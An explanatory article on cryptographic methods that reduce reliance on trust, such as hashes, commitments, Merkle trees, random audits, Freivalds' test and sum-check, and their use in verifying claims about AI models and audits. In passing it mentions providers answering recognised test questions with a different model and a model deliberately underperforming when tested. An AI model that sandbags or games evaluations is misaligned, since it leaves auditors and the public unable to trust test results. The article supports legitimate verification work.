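# Cryptographic methods for reducing the need for trust, and their use in verifying AI systems

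## What trust means and what cryptography can replace

Cryptography is best known for keeping messages secret, but since the 1980s much of the field has also worked on how one party can check another's claim without taking anyone's word for it. In cryptographers' terms, a prover makes a claim and supplies evidence for it, and a verifier checks the evidence without trusting the prover. Researchers now apply these methods to artificial intelligence, where developers make many claims about their systems that outsiders cannot check.

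Suppose an outside evaluator tests a company's new language model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. The evaluator does not have a copy of the model, so it sends questions to the company's online service and reads the answers. It finds nothing alarming and publishes that result. A few weeks later the company opens the service to the public, and the evaluator cannot tell whether the public gets the same model. According to Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, developers generally give evaluators this kind of access, letting them ask questions and see responses but keeping the training data, algorithms and model itself private.

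Something close to this has happened, though with a reasoning benchmark and without concealment. In December 2024 the ARC Prize foundation tested OpenAI's o3-preview on its ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The model scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% without the limit. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the o3 OpenAI released the following April scored 41% and 53% at its low and medium settings. *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*, published by ARC Prize, says OpenAI confirmed that the two were different models. That confirmation rested on OpenAI's word, and nothing in the December test tied its score to the later product.

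The 2024 talk *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?*, by Garg, Goel and colleagues, compares AI auditing with financial auditing. Investors read the same balance sheet that the accountant certified, but users of an AI service see only answers, which may come from a different model than the one the auditor certified. Sending more test questions to the public service is a weak remedy. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider could recognise the test questions and answer those with the genuine model.

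### Trust as vulnerability

In ordinary speech, trusting someone means thinking well of them, but in security engineering it means something closer to being vulnerable to them. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *What Is Security Engineering?* adopts the US National Security Agency (NSA) definition: a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, while a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In Anderson's example, an NSA employee seen selling secret keys to a foreign diplomat in an airport toilet is trusted but not trustworthy.

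By this definition, the evaluator trusts the company, whatever it thinks of the people there, because the published result would be irrelevant to the public if the company changed the model without announcing it. A trust assumption is a condition that a guarantee depends on and that the verifier does not check.

Audits of AI companies differ mainly in how many such assumptions they still rely on. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*, with cost estimates they call very uncertain.

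| Level | What the auditors still take on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | The company's own statements, largely at face value | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | That the areas they sampled are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | That the monitoring equipment works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
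| 4, very high | That nobody has a wholly new way to evade the checks or knows of a hidden flaw in well-studied cryptographic algorithms | Several million dollars a year |

Level 2 is the lowest level at which auditors check that the model they examined is the one the company deploys. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. Even level 4 still relies on a few assumptions.

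### Doing without a trusted third party

Two parties who distrust each other have traditionally relied on a third party they both accept, such as a bank, notary or auditor. In *The God Protocols*, the computer scientist Nick Szabo (1997) described the ideal third party as a deity on everybody's side who collects each party's secret input, computes the result correctly and reveals nothing else. Much of cryptography tries to achieve the same effect without a trusted third party, by using a protocol, which is a fixed set of rules for exchanging messages.

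A few years later, Szabo (2001) argued in *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes* that a designer who assumes a trusted third party has left the security problem unsolved and handed it to an organisation that someone must build, staff and pay for. His main example was the certificate authority, a firm that vouches for the identity of websites. The best-known authority charged several hundred dollars for a certificate, while the cryptographic software cost users a few dollars. Many certificates are now free, which weakens his point about price, but users still depend on the authorities that issue them. Szabo also relayed his colleagues' proposal to replace "trusts" with "is vulnerable to" throughout a protocol's description, which makes the risk of relying on a trusted third party explicit.

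Bitcoin turned this programme into a working currency. Digital money has a double-spending problem: a payer can sign the same coin over to two people. A central mint could catch this, but then everyone depends on the mint. In 2008 *Bitcoin*, a paper by the pseudonymous Nakamoto, proposed a payment system based on "cryptographic proof instead of trust". Payers announce every transaction publicly. Computers on the network gather transactions into blocks, and adding a block requires solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computing to solve but very little to check. Everyone accepts the chain of blocks that took the most computing to produce, so a cheat who wants to change an old payment must redo the computing for its block and all later ones, then overtake the rest of the network.

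Nakamoto's stated trust assumption is that honest participants together control more computing power than any group of attackers. Let $q$ be the chance that the attacker finds the next block and $p = 1 - q$ the chance that an honest participant does. If $q$ is smaller than $p$, an attacker who is $z$ blocks behind eventually catches up with probability $(q/p)^z$. An attacker with at least half the power is certain to catch up, however large $z$ is. By Nakamoto's calculation, a payee who wants the risk of a reversal below 0.1% must wait for 5 further blocks against an attacker with 10% of the power, 24 against one with 30%, and 340 against one with 45%. At ten minutes a block, 340 blocks take more than two days.

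### The dispute over "trustless"

Cryptographic tools replace trust in a person or firm with narrower assumptions. The word "trustless", which enthusiasts applied to blockchains and which has spread to other cryptographic tools, is therefore a misnomer. One protocol may depend on a certain mathematical problem being too hard for anyone to solve. Another depends on one honest party among several. Szabo describes a message sent through a chain of relays, which stays untraceable if at least one relay is honest but is lost if any relay fails. Hardware methods depend on an honest chip maker, and usually also on nobody having opened the device and tampered with it. Szabo concluded that all security protocols have holes, since none is free of such assumptions.

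Critics reply that this only moves the trust elsewhere. In *There's No Good Reason to Trust Blockchain Technology*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2019) wrote that Bitcoin's users still have to trust the cryptography, software, computers and network absolutely, because each is often a single point of failure. In practice, most users also depend on a few exchanges and wallet providers. If that trust is misplaced, they have no recourse. A bank can reverse a mistaken payment, but someone who forgets the login details for a bitcoin wallet loses everything in it.

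*Blockchain as a confidence machine* (De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers, 2020) applies the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence to blockchains. For Luhmann, trust is a choice to be vulnerable to someone else's decisions, while confidence is an expectation, based on knowledge or experience, that a system will keep working. People who have confidence hardly notice a risk. A blockchain produces confidence in a procedure, but the procedure keeps working only while a large number of mostly unknown participants refrain from colluding, so users still have to place a little trust in each of them. *How to Govern the Confidence Machine?* (2025), by the same authors, concludes that each new internet technology has shifted the problem of trust without removing it.

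Szabo published the best reply before blockchains existed. He granted that designers will seldom eliminate third parties, and that more often they will replace a complex and costly one with simpler ones plus mathematics. He called that "a big win" too. It is a win because people can examine a narrow assumption. An outsider would struggle to investigate whether a company will stay honest for five years under commercial pressure, but cryptographers all over the world have openly tried to break published algorithms, and each has good reason to announce a success.

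Both sides seem right about different cases. Schneier's complaint about recourse applies where code replaces an institution that could have corrected mistakes, as with payments. A proof about an AI system usually leaves the regulator and the courts in place and gives them better evidence, so much less recourse is lost. His other worry does apply to AI systems. A regulator who can't read a proof system's code depends on the people who can, and even a chip maker with a narrow role is a single firm whose failure would undo every guarantee that depends on its chips at once.

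### Integrity and confidentiality

Integrity and confidentiality are two kinds of guarantee about a computation that are easy to confuse. Integrity means that a given program, run on a given input, produced the stated output. Confidentiality concerns what anyone learns from the process. A company that publishes its model and lets everyone repeat the test offers integrity but no confidentiality. If it instead encrypts the model and announces a score, the model stays secret, but nobody else has a reason to believe the score.

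An AI audit usually needs both, in more than one direction. The developer wants to hide the model from the auditor, and the auditor wants to hide the test questions from the developer, who could otherwise train the model to pass them. Harack adds that questions about biological weapons may themselves be dangerous. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for this situation that uses attested hardware, meaning processors that can sign a report of what they have loaded. The protocol links the model and the test to a score, and later links each answer a user receives to the model that earned the score. It still requires trust in the hardware's maker.

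They considered running the whole procedure on chips from several makers. This helps integrity, because each user can rely on whichever maker they trust, but it hurts confidentiality, because one broken chip is enough to leak the model. The leak is also the harder failure to remedy. An auditor can repeat a faulty test, but a breach of privacy is often irreversible, as Szabo observed, and a leaked model cannot be recalled.

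### Hashes, finite fields and the parts of a model

Nearly every method for checking a claim about data uses a cryptographic hash function, a public algorithm that turns any input, from a sentence to a terabyte file, into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. It should be infeasible to find an input that has a given hash, or to find any two inputs that share a hash (a collision).

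*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) notes that SHA-256 collisions must exist, because there are twice as many 257-bit inputs as there are hashes. Nobody has found one, but the claim that finding one is infeasible is a mathematical trust assumption. It is supported by a long history of failed attempts to break the function, not by a proof.

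Many proof methods also need arithmetic in a finite field. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers from 0 to $p - 1$, where $p$ is a prime. Each result is replaced by its remainder on division by $p$. With $p = 7$ (real systems use far larger primes), $5 + 4$ is 2 and $3 \times 5$ is 1. Because $3 \times 5$ is 1, dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 5. Every number except 0 has such a partner, so one can add, subtract, multiply and divide without rounding.

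AI models, by contrast, compute with rounded decimal numbers, so proving a statement about a model generally requires converting the model first. With a scale of 1,000, 0.372 becomes 372, and −0.372 becomes $p - 372$. Garg and colleagues converted a small statistical model in a similar way and also replaced one of its functions with an approximation. Such a proof holds exactly for the converted model, but only approximately for the original.

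The numbers to convert are mainly the model's weights. A neural network is in effect a very long formula, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in it. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights. A forward pass is one run through the formula from input to output. In a language model, the output is a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the formula again, so a 500-token answer takes roughly 500 forward passes.

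Training sets the weights. In one training step, the computer runs forward passes on a batch of examples, measures the error $L$, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. In the simplest version, the update is $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L$, where $w$ stands for the weights, $\nabla L$ for the list of those effects, and $\eta$ for a small step size. Developers repeat this many times and save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as they go.

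The hash of a checkpoint serves as a short name for a model. Comparing two hashes shows whether the checkpoints are identical, but not whether they are similar. Companies often round a model's weights more coarsely to make it cheaper to run, and the rounded model has an unrelated hash. Schnabl and colleagues needed a separate step in their protocol to show that a rounded model came from a particular original.

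### Four claims about an AI system

People who ask for verification of AI may want any of four claims checked.

**Which model ran.** The evaluator in the opening case wants to know that the public gets the tested model, and a paying customer wants to know that they get the model they were billed for. Cryptographically, this means that a given answer came from weights with a given hash. This is the most precise of the four statements, but proving it doesn't show whether the model is any good.

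A buyer who pays another firm to train a model wants evidence that the firm used the agreed data and procedure, and a regulator may want to know that the data contained no dangerous material. A cryptographic proof can show that the weights were produced by training on a particular dataset and that the dataset passed a particular filter. It doesn't show that the filter catches everything dangerous.

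**How it behaves.** A proof about a model's behavior typically shows that the model got a particular score on a particular set of questions. People care about whether the model will act acceptably on questions nobody has asked yet, and a correct score can mislead them about that, for example if the model deliberately underperforms when tested.

Some claims are negative. A developer might claim that it has no undeclared model without safeguards, or a state that its civilian data centres do no military work. Such claims are hard to verify for a reason Nakamoto noted about payments, which is that confirming a transaction is absent requires knowing about all transactions. Even flawless proofs about every declared training run cannot rule out an undeclared one, so the verifier also needs some account of all the computing hardware. In the scheme of Brundage and colleagues, auditors miss hidden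 training runs at levels 1 and 2 and catch only the major ones at level 3.

Balan and colleagues reviewed cryptographic tools for the stages of a model's lifecycle, from raw data to the answer a user receives. As of 2025, they knew of no system that linked proofs for all these stages into one chain. Their framework has no stage for undeclared runs, which are outside any pipeline a developer chooses to show.

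## Commitments and random checks

A developer who publishes the hash of a checkpoint cannot later swap in a different checkpoint without the hashes differing. Cryptographers call a published value that fixes data in this way a commitment. It can also keep the data secret until the owner opens the commitment, which means revealing the data so that others can check that it matches.

In *Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, Damgård and Nielsen compare a commitment to writing a message on paper, locking it in a box and giving someone the box without the key. The writer can no longer change the message (the binding property), and the recipient can't read it until the key arrives (the hiding property).

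### Commitments from hashes

A bare hash $H(m)$ binds the sender to the message $m$ but often does little to hide it. Suppose an auditor commits to a verdict, "pass" or "fail", by publishing its hash. Anyone can hash both words and see which matches. Halevi and Micali, in *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing*, point out that the recipient of a bare hash can always rule out candidate messages this way.

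To prevent others from confirming a guess at the message $m$ by hashing it, the committer usually picks a long random value $r$, publishes $c = H(m, r)$, and reveals both $m$ and $r$ at the opening. Someone who guesses $m$ can't confirm it without also guessing $r$. This protection matters even for a model with billions of weights, which nobody could guess from scratch. If a company had secretly built its service on a freely downloadable model and published a bare hash of the weights, anyone could discover this by hashing the downloaded weights and comparing the results.

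The owner could open $c$ in two different ways only by finding two inputs with the same hash, so the commitment is binding if collisions are hard to find. Hiding requires more than this, because a hash function whose collisions are hard to find could still leak part of its input, such as the first bit of the message. *Commitment Schemes*, an online textbook chapter, notes that the hash form is provably hiding in the random oracle model, an idealisation that treats the hash function as a giant table of random values. Both properties of the hash form hold only against parties with limited computing power.

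No commitment scheme between two parties who see all of each other's messages can make both properties unconditional, as Damgård and Nielsen show. Suppose a commitment to 0 hides its content even from someone with unlimited computing power. Then some other random value must open the same commitment as 1, or that person could rule out 1. But a committer with unlimited computing power could find that value and switch to 1.

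Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, chose hiding. His scheme uses two public numbers $g$ and $h$ and a large prime $p$. To commit to a number $s$, the owner picks a random $t$ and publishes

$$c = g^s h^t \bmod p.$$

For every possible $s$, exactly one $t$ gives the same $c$, so $c$ alone reveals nothing about $s$. The commitment is binding only while the owner cannot work out which power of $g$ equals $h$ modulo $p$. With toy numbers $p = 23$, $g = 2$ and $h = 3$, a commitment to $s = 4$ with $t = 2$ is the remainder when $2^4 \times 3^2 = 144$ is divided by 23, which is 6. An owner who knows that $2^8$ leaves remainder 3 can calculate that $s = 7$ with $t = 3$ also gives 6, and can then open the commitment as either 4 or 7. When $p$ is a prime hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find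 that power.

The committer must therefore not pick $g$ and $h$. Pedersen suggested a trusted centre or a joint coin flip, and a common method today is to derive them by hashing a fixed public phrase. *Commitment Schemes* cites an electronic voting system built by Scytl and Swiss Post as a real case where someone could have exploited badly generated numbers. Multiplying two Pedersen commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents, which makes the scheme useful inside larger proofs.

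The choice between the two kinds of guarantee depends partly on how long the committed data must stay secret. If someone learns to break binding in 2040, a commitment opened in 2027 is unaffected, but an attack on hiding would expose the contents of every old commitment still on record. A developer that commits to weights it never intends to reveal therefore has good reason to want hiding to be unconditional.

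### Hashed answer keys

A test of dangerous knowledge needs an answer key, but publishing a key about biological weapons would spread the knowledge being tested. In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposed publishing the questions in plain text and the answers only as hashes. A developer puts the questions to its model, hashes the model's answers in the same way and counts the matches.

Several experts create the answer key. Each writes questions, hashes the answers, and sends the questions and hashes to an auditor, who passes the questions to the other experts. They answer the ones they can and send the auditor hashes of their answers. The auditor keeps only the questions on which enough experts' hashes match, and can therefore check the quality of the key without reading it.

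This scheme can't use a secret $r$, because every developer has to be able to compute the hashes. Bricman instead uses the question itself, which is public. This prevents an attacker from using one precomputed table of hashed answers for every question, but the attacker can still guess the answer to each question separately. A yes-or-no question takes at most two guesses. To slow the guessing, Bricman uses a hash function that takes about a minute per guess on one processor core. At that rate, trying 10,000 chemical names takes a week on one core, but only ten minutes on a thousand rented cores. That seems to me weak protection for anything dangerous, unless the list of plausible answers is very long.

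A language model further reduces the work of guessing. Even a model that rarely gets the answer right on its first try can rank the candidates by likelihood, so the attacker can try the most likely ones first. Bricman concedes this but replies that someone whose model needs only a few guesses already had part of the knowledge. The answers also have to match character for character, which limits the test to questions with a single short answer, such as a chemical's standard name. The protocol has no defence against a model that can produce the right answers but gives wrong ones.

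### Flipping a coin by telephone

In 1981 the computer scientist Manuel Blum posed a problem about a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to flip a coin over the telephone for the car. Bob doesn't want to call heads and then hear Alice announce that it came up tails. Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, solved this with a commitment based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Damgård and Nielsen give a simpler version that works with any commitment:

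1. Alice picks a random bit, 0 or 1, and sends Bob a commitment to it.
2. Bob picks a random bit and sends it openly.
3. Alice opens her commitment. If the two bits are equal the result is 0, and if they differ it is 1.

Binding stops Alice from changing her bit after she sees Bob's, and hiding stops Bob from choosing his based on hers. If at least one of them picks at random, the result is random whatever the other does.

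Blum's larger purpose was to force someone to use a random number even when a particular non-random number would suit them better, while letting them keep the number secret from their opponent. Training an AI model can call for the same thing. A training run starts from a seed, a number from which the software derives its "random" choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. A trainer free to choose the seed could try thousands and keep one that produces a result it wants to pass off as chance.

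To prevent this, the trainer commits to a random 256-bit number, the auditor replies with another, and the seed is the bitwise XOR of the two. If the first four bits are 1011 from the trainer and 0110 from the auditor, the seed begins 1101. The trainer can compute the seed and start work as soon as the auditor replies, but the auditor learns the seed only when the trainer opens the commitment. Showing that the trainer used this seed requires a separate check of the training run.

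The trainer still sees the result first, so if it dislikes the seed, it can blame a lost connection and ask to start again. To address this problem, Blum's protocol has the parties sign their messages and lets a judge force a reluctant party to finish. An auditor could get a similar effect by agreeing with the trainer in advance that an unopened commitment counts as a failed audit.

### Merkle trees

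A verifier needs the whole of a large file to check any part of it against a single hash. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the parts separately and then combining the hashes in pairs.

For example, the owner of eight items, $x_1$ to $x_8$, hashes each one to get $h_1$ to $h_8$, then hashes neighbouring pairs, so that $h_{12} = H(h_1, h_2)$ and so on. That leaves four hashes. Pairing again leaves two, $h_{1234}$ and $h_{5678}$. The owner hashes those together to get the root, and publishes only the root.

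To open $x_3$, the owner reveals it along with three hashes: $h_4$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{5678}$. The verifier hashes $x_3$ to get $h_3$, combines it with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, combines that with $h_{12}$ to get $h_{1234}$, and combines that with $h_{5678}$. If the result equals the published root, $x_3$ was the third item. To pass off a different item, the owner would have to find a collision somewhere along this path.

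Doubling the number of items adds only one hash to each opening. Starting from one item, 20 doublings give 1,048,576 items, so an opening takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. If Meta split the 405 billion weights of its largest Llama 3.1 model into that many pieces, each piece would hold about 386,000 weights. Meta could then open any one piece without revealing the others.

Opening $x_3$ reveals $h_4$, and if $x_4$ is easy to guess, the verifier can test guesses against $h_4$. To keep unopened items secret, the owner should hash each item with its own random value. Some proof systems replace the tree with a polynomial commitment, which fixes a mathematical function and lets the owner prove its value at any point.

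### Commit, then challenge

A commitment fixes a record whether or not the record is true. A trainer can invent an entire training log and publish its Merkle root, and every opening will match. The root still makes random checks useful, because the trainer can't change the log undetected after learning which entries the auditor will check.

Suppose the log has a million records, one for each training step. The trainer first publishes the root. The auditor then draws random numbers, asks for the corresponding records, repeats those steps and compares the results. This order is essential because a trainer who knew the choice in advance could carry out those steps honestly and make up the rest. Similarly, an evaluator who picks test questions after the developer has committed to a model knows that nobody tuned that model to them.

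If a fraction $f$ of the records is false, one random check misses with probability $1 - f$, and $k$ independent checks all miss with probability $(1-f)^k$. The auditor therefore catches the trainer with probability

$$1 - (1-f)^k.$$

With $f = 1\%$, 459 checks give a 99% chance of detection, since $0.99^{459}$ is just under 0.01. The formula does not depend on the size of the log, so 459 checks give the same chance for a billion records as for a million.

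Computer scientists worked out random checks in detail for cloud storage, where a customer wants to confirm that a provider still has a file without downloading it. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues give the example of a file of 10,000 blocks, 1% of them corrupted. Checking 460 random blocks detects the corruption with more than 99% probability. In their experiments, sampling cut the time to verify a 64-megabyte file from 1.8 seconds to about 0.4.

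Random checks are very poor at finding a single false record. If one record in a million is false, 459 checks find it about once in 2,200 attempts, and a 99% chance of finding it requires opening 990,000 records. How much this matters depends on the motive for cheating. Ateniese and colleagues distinguish a storage provider that deletes data to resell the space, which has to delete a lot, from one that hides a small accidental loss. Similarly, 44 checks have a 99% chance of catching a trainer that fakes a tenth of its steps to save on computing, but a trainer that slips in one batch of forbidden data may need to falsify only one record.

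Random checks of a stored file can miss a small corruption, so Ateniese and colleagues used error-correcting codes, which add redundant data so that the customer can rebuild a damaged file. Any damage too extensive to repair affects so many blocks that random checks are very likely to find it. With reasonable settings, this cut the risk of undetected harmful damage from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion.

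This remedy doesn't carry over directly to training, because it relies on the storage customer having the true file to encode. An auditor has no true log, and a trainer that invented a step would encode the invented step. Some modern proof systems avoid this problem by encoding a computation together with the rules it must follow, so that one wrong step causes errors in many of the places a verifier might check.

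The formula also assumes that the auditor can recognise a false record when they open it. An auditor who repeats a training step can detect wrong arithmetic, but can't tell from that whether the trainer had permission to use the text in that step.

### Public logs

Binding applies to each commitment separately, so a company could give a regulator one root and its customers another. Both would open correctly, and nobody would notice unless the regulator and the customers compared roots. A company could also commit to ten training runs and later open only the one that looks best.

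A public log makes both tricks harder. It is a list that anyone can read and that its operator can only add to. The operator keeps the entries in a Merkle tree and regularly publishes the root. The operator can then use a few hashes to prove that a commitment is in the log, or that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. The regulator and the customers accept only commitments that appear in the log, and everyone can see how many runs the company has registered.

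Such logs already exist for the website certificates that Szabo complained about. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari generally reject a public certificate unless there is evidence that its issuer submitted it to these logs, which lets website owners spot certificates issued in their name. Readers still have to trust the operator not to show different versions of the log to different people, so independent observers need to compare the roots they receive. A blockchain can also serve as the log, in which case readers rely on Nakamoto's assumption that honest participants control most of the computing power.

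### Commitments and promises

Game theorists use "commitment" in a different sense, to mean a credible promise or threat about one's future conduct. For example, a company might announce that it will stop training if a test shows a dangerous ability, and hope that its rivals will do the same. The announcement works only if the rivals know about it, so the company has to reveal its intentions, whereas a cryptographic commitment can work while its content stays secret.

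Publishing a hash doesn't force anyone to keep a promise. If a company publishes the hash of a policy that requires it to stop training, and later reveals the policy, readers can confirm that the text hasn't changed, but the company can still carry on training. Enforcement requires something else, such as a court, a deposit the company would lose, or equipment that somebody else controls. A program on a blockchain can hold the deposit and pay it out automatically, but someone still has to report whether the training stopped. The hash can help in a later dispute, as evidence of what the company had written down and when.

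## Interactive proofs and cheap checking of long computations

Random checks of a training log usually miss a single false step, and repeating every step takes as much computation as the training did. Computer scientists have found tests that cover every step of a computation at once and require far less work from the verifier than doing the computation.

### Freivalds' test

The simplest of these tests checks the product of two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A neural network's weights form matrices, and most of the work in a forward pass is multiplying them by other matrices or by vectors (single columns of numbers). The textbook method for multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices $A$ and $B$ takes $n^3$ multiplications, or about 69 billion for $n = 4096$, a common size in language models.

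*Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) describes a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds found in 1977 for checking a claimed product $C$ with much less computation. The verifier picks a vector $r$ of random numbers from a finite field and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. Since $Br$ is a vector, the verifier never multiplies two matrices. The test takes three matrix-vector products, or about 50 million multiplications.

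Suppose $A$ has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and $B$ has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover sends a matrix $C$ with 51 instead of 50. Working modulo 101, the verifier picks $r = (2, 3)$. Then $Br$ is (28, 38) and $A(Br)$ is (104, 236), which reduces to (3, 34). But $Cr$ is (104, 239), which reduces to (3, 37), so the verifier rejects.

The two results differ by 3, which is the prover's error of 1 times the second entry of $r$. This wrong answer therefore passes only if that entry is 0, which happens once in 101 times. The general argument is similar. If $C$ is wrong, the matrix $D = AB - C$ has a nonzero entry somewhere, say in row $i$ and column $j$. The test passes only if every entry of $Dr$ is zero, including

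$$d_{i1}r_1 + d_{i2}r_2 + \dots + d_{in}r_n.$$

Exactly one value of $r_j$ makes this sum zero, whatever the other entries of $r$ are. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most $1/|F|$, where $|F|$ is the number of elements in the field. This bound is the same whether the prover got one entry wrong or all 16.8 million. *A Simplified Proof For The Application Of Freivalds' Technique* (2009) shows that the bound rises to 1/2 if $r$ contains only 0s and 1s. The verifier then needs 20 repetitions to bring this probability below one in a million.

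The saving disappears when $B$ is a single column. A language model writing one token at a time multiplies each weight matrix by one vector, and Freivalds' test takes at least as much computation as that multiplication. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem for models with public weights. Each entry of the answer depends on only one row of the matrix, so checking a few random entries would take little computation, but it would usually miss a single wrong entry. *Maverick* therefore uses an error-correcting code, as Ateniese and colleagues did for stored files, to mix the rows into a longer list of combined rows, which has to happen only once per model. Mixing the server's answer in the same way spreads one wrong entry over many positions, so a few random checks are likely to detect it.

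In experiments, a laptop and a desktop computer had an untrusted server compute the matrix products for Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, and checked the results. They generated tokens 81 to 270 times as fast as they could alone. The user's computer still has to do the rest of the forward pass. The method also requires rounding the weights to whole numbers. This changed the tested models' perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by at most 0.2%.

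### Completeness and soundness

The general definition of such tests comes from Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*. In an interactive proof, a prover and a verifier exchange messages about a statement. The verifier may toss coins along the way, and at the end it accepts or rejects. The protocol must meet two conditions:

- **Completeness:** if the statement is true, an honest prover gets the verifier to accept with high probability. In most protocols in use, the verifier always accepts.
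- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept except with a small probability, whatever strategy it follows and however much computing power it has.

Either condition is trivial to meet alone, because a verifier that accepts everything has perfect completeness and one that rejects everything has perfect soundness. Freivalds' test meets both, and the prover's only message is $C$.

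Textbooks often allow a soundness error as high as 1/3, because repetition shrinks it quickly. If a false statement passes one run with probability 1/3, it passes all 40 of 40 independent runs with probability less than 1 in $10^{19}$.

One of their examples shows what a conversation can add. A number $y$ is a square modulo $N$ if some whole number's square leaves the same remainder as $y$ when divided by $N$. When $N$ is large and its factors are unknown, nobody has published an efficient way for an ordinary computer to tell squares from certain non-squares. Suppose a prover that can tell them apart claims that $y$ is not a square. The verifier picks a random $z$ and sends either $z^2$ or $yz^2$, depending on a secret coin toss. If the claim is true, only $z^2$ is a square, so the prover can always name the result of the toss. If $y$ is a square, both numbers are random squares and the prover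 can only guess. Its chance of guessing 20 tosses in a row is about one in a million.

According to Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, the verifier has to trust only the randomness of its own coin tosses. It doesn't need to know anything about the prover's honesty, software or hardware.

### Why polynomials expose errors

To check longer computations, cryptographers translate them into polynomials, which are formulas built from additions and multiplications, such as $x^2 + x + 2$. The degree of a polynomial in one variable is its highest power, here 2.

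Two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ have the same value at no more than $d$ points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. Their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most $d$, which can be zero at no more than $d$ points. If a prover sends the wrong polynomial and the verifier compares it with the right one at a random point in the field $F$, the verifier misses the error with probability at most $d/|F|$. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this bound to polynomials in several variables.

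Turning data into a polynomial therefore magnifies small differences. Thaler gives an example that uses arithmetic modulo 11. The lists 2, 1, 1 and 2, 1, 0 differ in one place out of three, but the polynomials with those coefficients, $2 + x + x^2$ and $2 + x$, differ at 10 of the 11 possible values of $x$. In a field of $2^{128}$ elements, a common size in practice, two lists of a million numbers that differ in a single place give polynomials that differ at almost every value of $x$.

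### The sum-check protocol

Sum-check, which Carsten Lund and three colleagues published in 1992, lets a prover convince a verifier of the sum of a polynomial's values over every assignment of 0s and 1s to its variables. A polynomial with 30 variables has more than a billion such assignments. The protocol removes one variable per round.

Take the polynomial

$$g(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1x_2 + 2x_1 + x_2$$

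and work modulo 101. Its values at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the true sum is 9. An honest run goes as follows:

1. The prover claims that the sum is 9.
2. The prover leaves $x_1$ open, writes $X$ for it, and adds up over $x_2$ only. This gives $g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 7X + 1$, which it sends. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to the claim: $1 + 8 = 9$.
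3. The verifier sends a random challenge, say 5, and computes $7 \times 5 + 1 = 36$. The prover must now show that $g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 36$.
4. The prover sends $g(5, X) = 16X + 10$. The verifier again checks the values at 0 and 1: $10 + 26 = 36$.
5. The verifier picks another random number, say 7, and computes $16 \times 7 + 10 = 122$, which is 21 modulo 101. It then works out $g(5, 7)$ from the original formula, also gets 21, and accepts.

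Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 10. If it sends the true polynomial $7X + 1$, the verifier sees that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 9. The prover must therefore send a false polynomial, such as $8X + 1$, whose values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 9. At the challenge 5 this gives 41, while the true value is 36, so the prover must now defend the false claim that $g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 41$. It sends $21X + 10$, because $10 + 31 = 41$. At 7 this gives 157, or 56 modulo 101. The verifier computes $g(5, 7)$ itself, gets 21 instead of 56, and rejects.

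The prover could have avoided detection only by luck. The lines $8X + 1$ and $7X + 1$ meet at 0, so if the first challenge had been 0, the remaining claim would have been true and the prover could have answered honestly from then on. The second false line gives the prover one more such chance, so the verifier accepts the false claim with probability at most 2 in 101.

In general, the risk of accepting a false claim is at most $vd/|F|$ for $v$ variables, each of degree at most $d$. With 30 variables of degree 2 and a field of $2^{128}$ elements, the risk is below one in $10^{36}$. The verifier must also reject any message whose degree is too high. Otherwise, in a field of 101 elements, the prover could send a polynomial of degree 100 that matches $7X + 1$ at every point except 0, and the verifier could catch the lie only if its random challenge were 0.

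The protocol saves the verifier no work when the sum has only four terms, but with a billion terms the verifier handles just 30 short messages and evaluates $g$ at a single point. If the prover can evaluate $g$ quickly, its work is only a constant factor more than computing the sum.

### From one sum to a whole computation

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum extended this to entire computations in *Delegating Computation* (2017). They first presented their protocol, called GKR after their initials, in 2008. It applies to a computation written as a circuit, which is a fixed network of additions and multiplications arranged in layers, with the inputs at the bottom and the outputs at the top. Each operation, or gate, combines two values from the layer below.

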